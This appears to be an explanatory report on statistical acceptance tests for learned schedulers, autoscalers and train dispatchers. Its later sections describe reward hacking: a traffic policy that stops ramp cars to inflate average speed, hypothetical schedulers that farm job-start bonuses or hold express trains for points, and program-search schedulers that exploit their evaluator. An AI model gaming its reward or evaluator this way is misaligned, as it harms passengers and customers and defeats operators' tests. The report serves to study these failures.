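# Acceptance tests for learned controllers in scheduling and resource management

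## What is a learned controller, and what does an acceptance test decide?

A learned controller is a decision rule for scheduling work or allocating resources that engineers fit to data or train by trial and error instead of writing it themselves. Data centres, factories and railways constantly need decisions about things like which machine runs a job, how many copies of a web service should be up, or which of two trains takes a junction first. Hand-written rules or experienced staff make most of these decisions today. An organisation uses an acceptance test to decide whether a learned controller is fit to take over, under a pass rule fixed before it sees any results. The learned controller under test is the candidate, and the controller it would replace is the incumbent.

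### Three controllers

A cluster job scheduler assigns incoming computing jobs to machines in a cluster, a pool of computers that share the work. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services on clusters, and Borg, Google's in-house equivalent, both do this in two steps, according to *Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026). First, filtering functions discard every machine that cannot take the job, for example because it lacks memory or is in the wrong region. Scoring functions then grade the remaining machines. One favours busy machines, to pack the work tightly, while another favours idle ones, to spread it out. The scheduler adds up the grades, usually with equal weights, and picks the machine with the highest total.

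The scheduler's only action is to choose a machine, and it observes little. *Learning to Schedule* (Timilsina and Shannigrahi, 2025) points out that the default Kubernetes scheduler uses the processor time and memory each job requests in advance and ignores current network congestion. A bad choice shows only once the job is running. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) profiles common control tasks in data centres. It estimates that the effects of placing a service take minutes to hours to become visible, and it rates placement as hard to reverse and high-risk. Moving a running service to another machine takes time and can interrupt the service.

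An autoscaler sets the number of copies of a service. It observes how busy the copies are and how many requests are queueing, then adds a copy, removes one or leaves the number unchanged. The effect shows within seconds or minutes. Khilji and colleagues call the action partly reversible because the autoscaler can restart a stopped copy a moment later but can't recover a request that timed out in between. The usual incumbent is the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, the rule that comes with Kubernetes. In the configuration that Khilji and colleagues rebuilt from its specification, it compares measured utilisation with a target every 15 seconds and scales the number of copies in proportion. With a target of 50%, four copies running at 75% become six. The rule ignores deviations of less than 10% of the target, and it removes copies only when the lower need has lasted 300 seconds, so that it doesn't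 react to every dip.

A train dispatcher decides the order and routes of trains when the timetable breaks down. In Germany, people still do most of this work. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe dispatchers who monitor long corridors, decide mostly from past experience and telephone instructions to the local staff who set the signals. Schneider, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a learned dispatcher for DB InfraGO, the network operator within Deutsche Bahn. For each train, it observes a branching tree of the tracks ahead, including the positions of points and nearby trains, and a summary of trains further away. It can change the train's speed and switch the points ahead of it. A separate safety system, the interlocking, prevents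 collisions whatever the dispatcher commands.

A train responds to a command at once, but the effect that matters may come later. Schneider and colleagues warn that a wrong routing decision can end in congestion or deadlock much later and far from its cause. Since a train cannot steer around the one in front, there may be no easy way to undo the mistake. An autoscaler's mistake shows up while the responsible engineer is still watching, but a dispatcher's may show up at another station, where nobody connects it with the original command.

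Operators judge all these controllers by a few common measures. Throughput is the amount of work a system completes in a given time, such as jobs per hour. A latency percentile is the delay that a given percentage of requests do not exceed. If the 99th percentile is 200 milliseconds, 99% of requests take no longer than that. A service-level objective (SLO) is a stated target for a service, such as answering 99% of requests within 200 milliseconds. A deadlock occurs when each member of a group waits for a resource that another member holds, so none can proceed, as when two trains face each other on a single track.

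### How a controller learns

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from the consequences of its own decisions. At each step it receives a description of the situation, the state. It chooses an action, and a number comes back, the reward. The rule that links states to actions is the policy, and the policy is what an operator would eventually deploy. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

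return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected return, its average over many possible runs, goes up.

The learned train dispatcher is trained with a simple reward of +1 for each stop that a train reaches and +1 for the final destination. The reward has no term for punctuality or deadlock. Trains have a reason to arrive sooner only because later rewards are discounted, and a stuck train adds nothing more to the return. Each step covers 20 seconds, so if the discount factor γ were 0.99 per step, a stop reached after ten minutes would add 0.74 to the return and the same stop after twenty minutes would add 0.55. Schneider and colleagues trained this policy for 13 million steps, or a little over eight years of simulated traffic, in about 72 hours of computing. That much trial and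 error would be impossible on a real railway.

Supervised learning is simpler where records exist, because it needs no reward and no experiments on live traffic. Timilsina and Shannigrahi ran 60 kinds of job ten times on each machine of a six-machine test cluster, and recorded the state of the network and the machines before every start. They used these 3,600 samples to train a model to predict how long a job would take on a given machine, and the scheduler picks the machine with the shortest prediction. It found the fastest machine more often than the default Kubernetes scheduler, though they call the results preliminary.

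Many of the rules that learned controllers would replace are old. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, which advocates rebuilding the operating system around learned policies, points out that Linux still shares processor time using an algorithm first proposed in 1995 and defaults to a 20-year-old rule for network congestion. Borg also relies on engineered rules, packing tasks by priority. Such rules are robust and need little computation, but they contain assumptions about workloads and hardware that may no longer be true. Khilji and colleagues, though not enthusiasts, accept the case for learning in principle, because a hand-tuned rule acts one step at a time and needs retuning for each deployment, whereas a learned policy can anticipate demand and weigh many choices together. An acceptance test has to determine whether a particular learned policy does better than a particular rule.

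### A decision with two possible errors

The test ends in a decision to accept or reject the candidate, and either decision can be wrong. The organisation may accept a candidate that harms the operation or reject one that would have improved it.

Accepting a harmful controller usually hurts other people first, such as customers whose requests time out, owners of jobs that finish late and passengers on the platform. Next are the engineers who have to find out at night what went wrong, which can take a while. People can often recognize a foolish answer from a chatbot, but nobody reads the thousands of small decisions a scheduler makes, and the SIGOPS article on *LDOS* warns that wrong ones can be hard to detect and catastrophic. On a railway the harm can also fall unevenly. Deutsche Bahn's network operator must treat all train companies alike, so a dispatcher that cut total delay at the expense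 of one company would be unacceptable, however large the cut. Zieger and Richta cite this duty as a reason for rejecting a purely learned method, whose decisions are hard to explain and hard to prove optimal.

The harm from rejecting a good candidate is harder to notice. The operator keeps paying for idle machines or travellers keep waiting, but nothing triggers an alarm or an incident report. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a new scheduling heuristic for Borg, which its AI system AlphaEvolve discovered, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. If a reviewer had rejected that heuristic, Google would have gone on losing that capacity every day.

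A stricter pass rule makes harmful acceptances rarer but wrongful rejections more common, and only better evidence reduces both. How strict to be therefore depends on how serious each error is, which differs a good deal among the three controllers. An operator who can switch back to the old autoscaler within a minute can use a more lenient rule than one whose network may lock up before the fault is visible.

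The acceptance decision is easy to confuse with training, benchmarking and monitoring, which produce similar-looking numbers. Training uses results to change the policy, whereas an acceptance test holds the policy fixed, because a candidate that changes during the test is no longer the one that would go into service. A benchmark in a research paper compares methods on problems that other researchers can also use, and it may leave out most of what surrounds the method in practice. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* that the time a model takes to produce an answer is not the response time of the complete system, which may still have to repair and check the schedule. Khilji and colleagues, who re-ran three well-known learned systems, found published results that leave out the controllers operators actually use. An acceptance test compares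 one trained candidate with the incumbent at one site. Monitoring tracks a controller that is already in service. It can limit the damage from a wrong acceptance, but some damage has already happened by the time it raises an alarm.

The decision also recurs for many learned controllers, because workloads drift and teams retrain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists a retraining schedule as an ordinary part of production use. The SIGOPS article goes further and proposes an operating system that would monitor its own policies, then retrain and update them automatically when they stop meeting the needs of applications. Each retraining produces a new candidate that may behave differently from the old one in some rare state, even with the same architecture and reward, so the old test result does not simply carry over.

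Small error rates also matter more when the test is repeated. Suppose that one retrained candidate in ten is harmful and that the test passes one harmful candidate in twenty. A team will then deploy a harmful controller about once every four years if it retrains weekly, and nearly twice a year if it retrains daily. Published experience offers little guidance here. In the scheduling studies that Liu and colleagues examined, direct evidence about revalidation after a change was scarcer than evidence about performance.

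### How far learned control has reached production

Researchers have spent more than a decade on reinforcement learning for running data-centre services, but Khilji and colleagues write that it "is not used in production at scale". They report that hand-written rules still control load balancing and service placement, and that the evidence for learned resource allocation comes only from simulation. Google's Autopilot comes closest to being an exception. It scales services using moving-window statistics and a model trained by supervised learning.

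*MaRCA* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that uses reinforcement learning to decide how much computation to give each advertising request. It has run since November 2024, handles hundreds of billions of requests a day and, by the company's own figures, raised advertising revenue by 16.67% on the same hardware. This shows that reinforcement learning can work at very large scale, but here the learned revenue estimate does not determine the decision alone. For each request, the system picks the action a with the largest value of Q(s,a) − λC(s,a), where Q is the learned estimate of revenue in state s, C is the estimated computation the action will use and λ is the weight given to computation. A separate component forecasts traffic and adjusts λ to keep total computation within budget.

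Liu and colleagues, whose revised text covers literature up to August 2026, found four scheduling systems with a learned part in documented routine use. These systems plan assembly, photolithography, naphtha cracking and work in a chip factory. At Lenovo, which uses the assembly system, human planners review and modify the schedules. Five more systems, four of them computing systems, had reached a physical experiment or a testbed. Liu and colleagues chose their studies by hand and warn that the counts do not show how common such systems are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that many papers labelled "real-world" contain only simulations or tests on past data, which is a reason to doubt larger counts.

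In much of what companies present as AI scheduling, a hand-written rule makes the decisions and learning supplies one of its inputs. Google's *LAVA* (2024) describes a way to place virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent. A model predicts how long each one will run, and a placement algorithm uses the predictions to keep whole physical machines free. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* explains that the model predicts a range of lifetimes with their probabilities, and that the system keeps updating this prediction. Google runs one version, NILAS, across its fleet for one family of virtual machines. Asenov and colleagues, at Huawei, let reinforcement learning choose only the weights of the scoring functions in a cluster scheduler. In a simulator, this improved performance by 33% on average over fixed weights. The Borg heuristic from AlphaEvolve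 is even further from a learned controller, because an AI system found it but the data centre runs it as a fixed rule.

German railways have both kinds under development. ADA-PMB, the assistant that Zieger and Richta describe, searches for a good plan by mathematical optimisation, for at most 60 seconds at a time, using a learned model's hints about where to look. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports its introduction in four regions, where it makes recommendations to a human dispatcher, who decides. The fully learned dispatcher is much further from service. *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025), from the rail modernisation programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, reports a 94% success rate in simulations with up to 41 trains. The programme's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*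 gives 2029 as the planned start of operation, on the suburban railway in Stuttgart.

This difference in design changes what a test has to cover. ADA-PMB's optimiser can ignore a hint, so a bad one slows it down and may leave the dispatcher without a recommendation for that minute. When a policy sets the points itself, the only later check is the interlocking, which prevents collisions but not deadlock. Liu and colleagues describe mixed schedulers, in which a learned model fixes some assignments and an optimiser fills in the rest. The optimiser's guarantee then covers only the choices the model left open. Before choosing a measure or a pass limit, testers therefore need to know which of the learned part's decisions no later component can reverse.

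## How does a test based on reward improvement work?

A reward-improvement test accepts a candidate when the evidence shows that its expected return is higher than the incumbent's. In 2022, VMware's Aria Graph AI project regularly retrained a controller that adjusts how a data centre uses its resources. After each retraining on traces from customers' systems, someone had to choose between the new version and the old one. In *Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters*, Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues call comparing reward statistics over a test set the traditional way to choose. In one of their experiments, four versions trained about a week apart scored between 131.5 and 132.1, so close that a pass rule is needed to distinguish real improvement from chance.

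### The pass rule

The expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

where E stands for the average over all the runs that could happen. Nobody can observe J directly. A tester can only estimate it from a limited number of runs, and the estimate may come out too high by chance. The rule therefore asks for more than a positive difference:

accept the candidate if L > 0, where L is a lower confidence bound on J(candidate) − J(incumbent).

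A 95% lower bound, L, exceeds the true difference in at most 5% of tests. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the true difference is zero or negative, so L can be positive only when it exceeds the true difference. Accepting only when L is positive therefore means wrongly accepting such a candidate at most 5% of the time.

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the candidate, and write down the workload, the number of runs n and the permitted error rate.
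2. Run both controllers on the same n sequences of arrivals and record the returns.
3. For each sequence, subtract the incumbent's return from the candidate's.
4. Compute the mean d and the standard deviation s of these differences.
5. Compute L = d − t·s/√n, where t comes from a standard table (Student's t distribution), and accept the candidate if L is above zero.

Suppose 30 paired runs give a mean difference of 4 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10/√30, or about 1.83, and t is 1.70 for 30 runs. L is 4 − 1.70 × 1.83, or about 0.9, so the candidate passes. If the standard deviation were 15 with the same mean difference, L would be about −0.7 and the candidate would fail.

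The table value assumes that the mean difference roughly follows a normal distribution. Khilji and colleagues, who also used 30 pairs per comparison, avoided this assumption with a bootstrap. They drew 30 differences at random from the 30 observed, with repeats allowed, did this 5,000 times, and read the interval from the spread of the resulting means. Both methods need the pairs to be independent. For a learned autoscaler, Khilji and colleagues had cut their 30 windows from one long recording, so a backlog could carry over from one window to the next. They found that neighbouring windows were only weakly correlated, and repeating the analysis with blocks of windows changed none of the conclusions.

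### Why both controllers face the same arrivals

Random arrivals can hide the difference between two schedulers. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, show this with a load balancer that sends each arriving job to one of two identical servers. If a burst of large jobs follows a good decision, the queues grow and the return is poor, while a bad decision can look good if few jobs arrive after it. During training, they therefore compared each return with the return expected for that sequence of arrivals. This made the training signal's variance 50 times smaller, and the resulting policy earned 33% more reward in tests.

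An acceptance test gets a similar benefit from paired runs, in which both controllers face the same arrivals and only the differences count. Statisticians call the technique common random numbers. The variance of one difference is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two controllers' returns and ρ is the correlation between them. In the example above, suppose that each controller's return has a standard deviation of 20 and that ρ is 0.875. The variance of a difference is then 400 + 400 − 700 = 100, which gives the standard deviation of 10. If each controller had faced its own arrivals, ρ would be zero and L would be about −4.6, so the same candidate would fail. Without pairing, the testers would need 240 runs of each controller to match the precision of 30 pairs.

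Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured such correlations in an economic simulator, comparing tax policies with and without a universal basic income. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator and so fixes every random event in a run. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Treating the runs as independent made the confidence interval for the effect on output per head ten times as wide. The seed in that study also fixed the course of training, so the results of two already trained schedulers may correlate less.

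A shared seed does not always keep two runs matched. Once the candidate sends a job to a different machine, the simulator may use the next random number for a machine failure instead of the next job's size, and the runs have little in common after that. Testers can prevent this by tying each random number to an event, so that job 500 has the same size and arrival time in both runs. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which applies this event-keyed matching to the training of language-model agents, shows by counterexample that pairing does not always reduce variance. If one controller tends to do well on the arrivals where the other does badly, ρ is negative and pairing makes the test less precise. To check whether pairing helped, testers can compare the variance of the differences with the sum of the two controllers' separate variances. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques*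 (2013), on factory and call-centre simulations, repeats the textbook advice that only a rerun without pairing can reveal this, which seems too pessimistic.

For a fixed number of runs, a smaller variance makes the test less likely to accept a useless change or reject a useful one. According to *DC-Ada* (2026), shared random numbers reduce both errors in teams of robots that adopt a change only if it improves their return.

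### Testing on the incumbent's records alone

Paired runs need a simulator or a way to replay recorded arrivals, and either can be biased. Some operators have only records of the incumbent and don't want to try an unproven candidate on live traffic. They can use importance weighting to estimate the candidate's return from those records. This method gives more weight to runs in which the incumbent acted as the candidate would have.

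Take an artificially simple autoscaler that, at every decision, adds a copy with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. The candidate would add a copy with probability 0.8. Whenever the record shows an added copy, the tester divides the candidate's probability by the incumbent's and gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Whenever it shows no action, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weight of a run is the product of its ratios, so a run with two additions and one pause has weight 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4, or about 1.02. The tester multiplies each run's return by its weight and averages the results:

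estimated J(candidate) = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of run i and Gᵢ its return. This works without any model of the system. The probability of a run depends on the controller's choices and on how the system responds to them, and the responses cancel out in the ratio because they follow the same laws under both controllers.

Each run's weight is a product with one factor per decision, so the weights spread out as runs get longer, although their average is always 1. In this example their variance is 1.36ᴴ − 1 for a run of H decisions, which is about 21 after ten decisions. An autoscaler that decides every 15 seconds makes 240 decisions an hour, and by then the variance is about 10³². Almost every run has a weight near zero, and the estimate depends on a few runs with enormous weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through a similar case in which the variance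 rises from 2.8 at four steps to 5.8 billion at 64. In its simulation of 100,000 runs, the measured variance was lower at 64 steps than at 32, even though the true variance is higher, because the runs that carry most of the weight were too rare to appear.

One remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, but *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that this version can still need a number of runs that grows as 2ᴴ. Another is to weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this doesn't always reduce the variance. In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026), this method and other classic ones gave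 unreliable estimates on simulated control tasks of up to 1,000 steps, even though 90% of the recorded actions came from the policy under evaluation.

A more promising approach compares how often the two controllers visit each state, which avoids the long product. According to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026), efficient methods exist if the records contain every state through which a decision has long-term effects and if the next state depends only on the current one. Otherwise, the variance of generic methods still grows exponentially. A cluster scheduler whose records leave out network congestion probably doesn't meet these conditions.

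Many incumbents also never act at random. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler, for example, is a fixed rule: it always makes the same choice in the same situation. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) points out that every weight is zero if two policies never choose the same action. When both policies are fixed rules, a single disagreement gives a run zero weight, and the records cannot show what the candidate's choice would have led to. Randomised records help, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the variance stays exponential for a fixed-rule candidate even if the recorded controller chose uniformly at random. Importance weighting is therefore practical mainly for short runs or for candidates that rarely differ from the incumbent.

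### High-confidence policy improvement

The best-known acceptance test of this kind is the safety test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). It builds on the same researchers' method for putting a lower confidence bound on a weighted estimate, published earlier that year in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. The user chooses a minimum acceptable expected return and an error rate δ, and the algorithm either returns a policy or reports that it has found no solution.

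The test first splits the recorded runs, using one fifth for training and four fifths for testing. It uses the training part to find a single candidate policy, preferring policies that look likely to pass. It then computes the candidate's weighted returns once on the test part and accepts the candidate if their lower bound reaches the floor. The split matters because a search that tries many policies on the same data will find some that look good by luck. Even trying two policies can double the chance of a wrong acceptance to 2δ.

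Weighted returns are hard to bound because a few are very large. Thomas and colleagues compare three bounds. The first caps the large values and holds for any distribution, but it needs the most data. The other two use the t distribution and a bootstrap, and their error rates are only approximate. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the test could accept an improvement after 900 runs with the first bound, or after 400 when the algorithm kept its search closer to the existing policy. With the bootstrap, it could accept improvements after as few as 50. Wrong acceptances stayed below 0.6% when 5% was allowed, and there were none in a small grid puzzle or in an advertising problem based on a large company's data. None of these problems involved scheduling, and runs of the grid puzzle lasted at most ten steps.

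In these experiments, the floor was an estimate of the existing policy's performance. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the same rule for a self-driving system, which adopts a new policy only if the lower bound on that policy's return exceeds the current policy's estimated return. This is slightly weaker than a bound on the difference between the two returns, because it treats the current policy's return as exactly known.

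The guarantee also covers only one test at a time. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in k repeated tests. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. With δ at 5%, the limit is 50% after ten retrained candidates and 100% after twenty, which is no guarantee at all. The method also assumes that the system will keep behaving as it did in the records. If it doesn't, the guarantee is only approximate.

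### Candidates that stay close to the incumbent

Instead of testing a finished candidate, engineers can train one that departs from the incumbent only where the records support it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the incumbent's probability for that action. Elsewhere it is free to choose whatever gives the highest return in a model estimated from the records. With probability 1 − δ,

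J(candidate) ≥ J(incumbent) − ζ

where ζ is a tolerated loss that shrinks as the threshold rises. The tolerated loss grows only in proportion to the planning horizon, whereas the data that importance weighting needs can grow exponentially.

The theory still requires a lot of data. One experiment used a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves. For a 5% error rate and a tolerated loss of one tenth of the maximum return, the formula requires about eight million records of every move from every square before the policy can do without copying. This threshold is treated as a setting to tune, and lowering it weakens the guarantee. In experiments repeated 100,000 times with new data, the method still did better than its rivals both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

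Recent work has applied parts of this idea to scheduling. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden and Bukhsh, 2025) trains schedulers for job shops, where each job must pass through several machines in order, using only records of existing rules. The learned policies match or beat those rules on standard benchmarks. This is evidence of good average performance, but it does not limit the chance of accepting a worse policy. Asenov and colleagues tune the weights of an existing cluster scheduler instead of replacing it, and cite safety in production as a consideration.

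In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) provide a newer guarantee, which keeps the expected value of a chosen loss, such as the rate of rule violations, below a level that the user sets. Their method limits how much more likely the new policy may make any action than a trusted policy does, and uses the trusted policy's data to set that limit. They warn against estimating the risk of many candidates and choosing the least cautious one that looks safe, because this favours candidates whose risk happens to be underestimated. They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not on schedulers.

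### What a pass establishes

A pass means the candidate's average return is higher than the incumbent's under the tested workload, according to a method with a stated error rate. It gives no assurance about other workloads or about quantities the reward leaves out.

An average improvement can also come mostly from a few runs. Khilji and colleagues tested Decima, a learned scheduler for jobs made up of dependent stages, against a rule that divides the machines in fixed shares. On a workload with more very large jobs, Decima's average completion time was better, and the 95% interval for the difference was above zero. But Decima did better in only 16 of the 30 paired runs, and a few large wins produced most of the average improvement. That may be enough for an operator who cares about the total, but it may not be for one who has promised each customer a finishing time.

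The 5% error rate is the chance that the test accepts a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent. The chance that an accepted candidate is no better can be much higher. Suppose a team tests 200 candidates, of which 20 are better than the incumbent and 180 are exactly as good. If the test detects 80% of the better ones, it accepts 16 of them and about nine of the others, so more than a third of the accepted candidates are no improvement. A failure also doesn't show that a candidate is worse. If the true difference in the 30-run example were exactly 4, the test would still reject the candidate about three times in ten.

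A small improvement can pass the test if there are enough pairs. With 10,000 pairs and the same standard deviation, an average difference of 0.2 would pass. An operator who needs a larger gain to justify the change can require L to exceed that minimum gain instead of zero.

### The case for the test

Schedulers must balance competing goals, such as finishing more jobs and keeping small jobs from waiting. The test has the advantage of combining these goals into one reward, with their relative weights fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team could look through a dozen measures and report whichever improved.

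The test also measures return, the quantity the candidate was trained to increase, so it checks whether the candidate learned what its designers intended. If return rose in training but not in the test, the engineers know to look for overfitting or a difference between the training and test workloads. The test has a stated error rate, which an expert's impression or a successful demonstration does not provide.

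This test is the right one if the reward measures what the operator values and the operator cares about the average. The advertising controller at JD.com comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, since it aims at revenue and the company earns the total over billions of requests. The test cannot check whether the reward measures what the operator values, however many runs it includes, because it scores every run with the same reward.

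## Why can reward rise while the operation gets worse?

Reward can rise while an operation gets worse if the reward leaves out some harm, gives it too little weight, or is totaled before the harm occurs.

### Weights can hide a cost

When a reward combines several goals, a small weight can make a large cost almost invisible. This happened with Rossi, a learned autoscaler that takes its name from the first author of the paper that introduced it. Its reward is the negative of this cost:

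cost = 0.90 × service-level violations + 0.09 × resources used + 0.01 × reconfigurations

A reconfiguration is a change to the number or size of a service's copies, and churn is how often a controller makes such changes. Khilji and colleagues report that in their runs without any disturbance, Rossi made about 1,500 reconfigurations per test window, while a simple threshold rule made 56. If the cost counts each one as a single unit, the 1,444 extra reconfigurations add only about 14 to the total, so an engineer who looked only at the total would not notice the extra churn.

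When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on churn from 0.01 to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead over Rossi widened from 99 to 487 cost units. (Elsewhere, their paper gives the original lead as 85.8 and doesn't explain the difference.) But the rule was already ahead, and no verdict changed at any weight they tried. A reward-improvement test against this rule would have rejected Rossi either way, so although the weights concealed a large difference in behaviour, they did not cause a wrong acceptance.

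Such weights could cause this problem elsewhere. With a weight of 0.90 on service-level violations and 0.01 on reconfigurations, one unit of violations adds the same penalty as 90 reconfigurations, so a candidate that removes one unit can add 89 reconfigurations and still lower the total. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the site. Restarting a small web service causes almost no disruption, while a database may need minutes to reload its data.

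Someone has to choose the weights, and the choice can decide the verdict. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), language models write and repeatedly improve programs that manage computer systems. One task is to reorder the rows and fields of a table so that consecutive prompts to a language model begin with the same text, which lets the model reuse earlier work. The score is

0.5 × hit rate + 0.5 × 1/(1 + run time)

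where the hit rate is the share of text the model can reuse and the run time is that of the reordering program. A follow-up paper from the same group, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), uses weights of 0.95 and 0.05 for the same task, although its text still calls them equal.

Suppose an incumbent has a hit rate of 0.70 and runs for one second, while a candidate has a hit rate of 0.60 and runs for a third of a second. The candidate scores higher than the incumbent with equal weights (0.675 to 0.60) but lower with the later weights (0.61 to 0.69). The programs are the same in both comparisons, and testing cannot determine which weights are right.

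### Averages can hide slow requests

Suppose the incumbent controller answers every request in 100 milliseconds, while a candidate answers 98% of requests in 50 milliseconds and the other 2% in 2,000. The candidate's mean delay is 89 milliseconds, so a reward that penalizes total delay goes up. But its 99th percentile delay is 2,000 milliseconds, 20 times the incumbent's.

A reward that sums delays counts every millisecond equally, no matter who waits. If the incumbent answers every request in 100 milliseconds, and the candidate answers 98 of every 100 requests in 50 milliseconds and the other two in 2,000, the candidate saves 4,900 milliseconds on the fast requests and adds 3,800 on the slow ones. Its mean delay falls to 89 milliseconds, so its reward is higher. The slow requests could take as long as 2,550 milliseconds each before the mean returned to 100. But if the operator has promised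 to answer 99% of requests within 200 milliseconds, the candidate breaks a promise that the incumbent keeps.

A designer could instead subtract one point for every request that takes longer than 200 milliseconds. The candidate would then lose two points per hundred requests and fail. But the penalty is the same whether a request takes 201 milliseconds or ten minutes, so training can produce a controller that abandons late requests to answer others in time.

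### Rare stoppages disappear in the mean

A train dispatcher that sometimes causes a deadlock can have a lower average delay than one that never does. Suppose the incumbent causes 500 minutes of delay per shift, summed over all trains. The candidate causes 300 in 99% of shifts, but in the other 1% it deadlocks and causes 4,980. Its mean is 0.99 × 300 + 0.01 × 4,980, or about 347, so it passes. At three shifts a day, it will deadlock the line about once every 33 days.

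A small test is more likely to reject this candidate than a large one. The figures here ignore all variation between shifts other than deadlocks. In 30 paired shifts, there is a 74% chance of seeing no deadlock, and the candidate then passes easily. If one deadlock occurs, the mean saving falls to 44 delay-minutes and the standard error rises to 156, so the lower bound is far below zero and the candidate fails. With 1,000 paired shifts, about ten deadlocks will occur, but the standard error is only about 15. The mean saving is then about 153 and the lower bound about 129, so the candidate is almost certain to pass. The larger test estimates the mean saving correctly, but the mean is the wrong measure for deciding whether to accept the candidate.

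The test would reject the candidate on its true mean only if it counted each deadlock as more than 20,300 delay-minutes, about four times the delay the deadlock causes. An operator might defend such a figure, because delay-minutes leave out the passengers stuck between stations and the crews who have to clear the line. But someone has to set the figure before the test, and one that seems generous, such as double the actual delay, would still let the candidate pass.

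### Rewards that stand in for the goal

Designers often reward a proxy that is easy to measure instead of what they want. In the best-known systematic study of the consequences, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine proxy rewards for simulated road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained policies on each proxy, then scored them on the true objective.

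In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy replaces this with a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge with little disturbance to other cars. Larger ones learned to keep the cars they controlled stopped on the ramp, so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

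If 19 cars drive at 20 metres per second and one merges at 15, the average speed is 19.75. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 22, the average rises to 20.9. A dispatcher rewarded for average train speed could raise it the same way, by holding a slow freight train in a siding all day.

Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways a proxy can go wrong. It may include the right goals but weight them wrongly. It may measure a different quantity, as in the highway example. Or it may cover only part of the system, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and congestion moves to the side streets. Five of the nine proxies produced policies that did worse on the true objective. In four of those five, performance fell suddenly once the controller's neural network reached a certain size. A reward that worked before may therefore fail when an operator retrains the controller with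 a larger network.

Checking that the reward and the goal usually move together doesn't remove this risk. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy. Only the highway speed proxy had a negative correlation, but other policies exploited proxies with a clearly positive one. The correlation was also lower for fully trained policies than for policies early in training. A team that checks its reward against the incumbent's records learns how well the reward matches the goal under the incumbent, but the candidate may reach situations where the reward rises and the operation gets worse.

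Unusual behaviour does not reliably reveal a policy that earns more reward while making the operation worse. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Some parts of a reward exist only to help training. Few jobs finish while a scheduler is still learning, so a designer may add a point for every job it starts. If the scheduler can stop and restart jobs, it can collect that point repeatedly without finishing any. The German train dispatcher gets one point for each stop that a train reaches, which could also distort its choices. A local train with ten stops ahead is worth more points than an express with two, so the dispatcher may earn more points by holding the express, even if the express carries more passengers. Testers can leave training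 bonuses out of the score, but only if they know which terms are bonuses.

### Schedulers that exploit their evaluator

The clearest recent cases in scheduling come from program search, the method behind *Barbarians at the Gate* and the AlphaEvolve heuristic that Google uses in Borg. A language model rewrites a scheduling program, an evaluator scores each version on test workloads, and the next round starts from the best versions. This produces ordinary code rather than a trained policy, but the search still selects for a single number, as reinforcement learning does.

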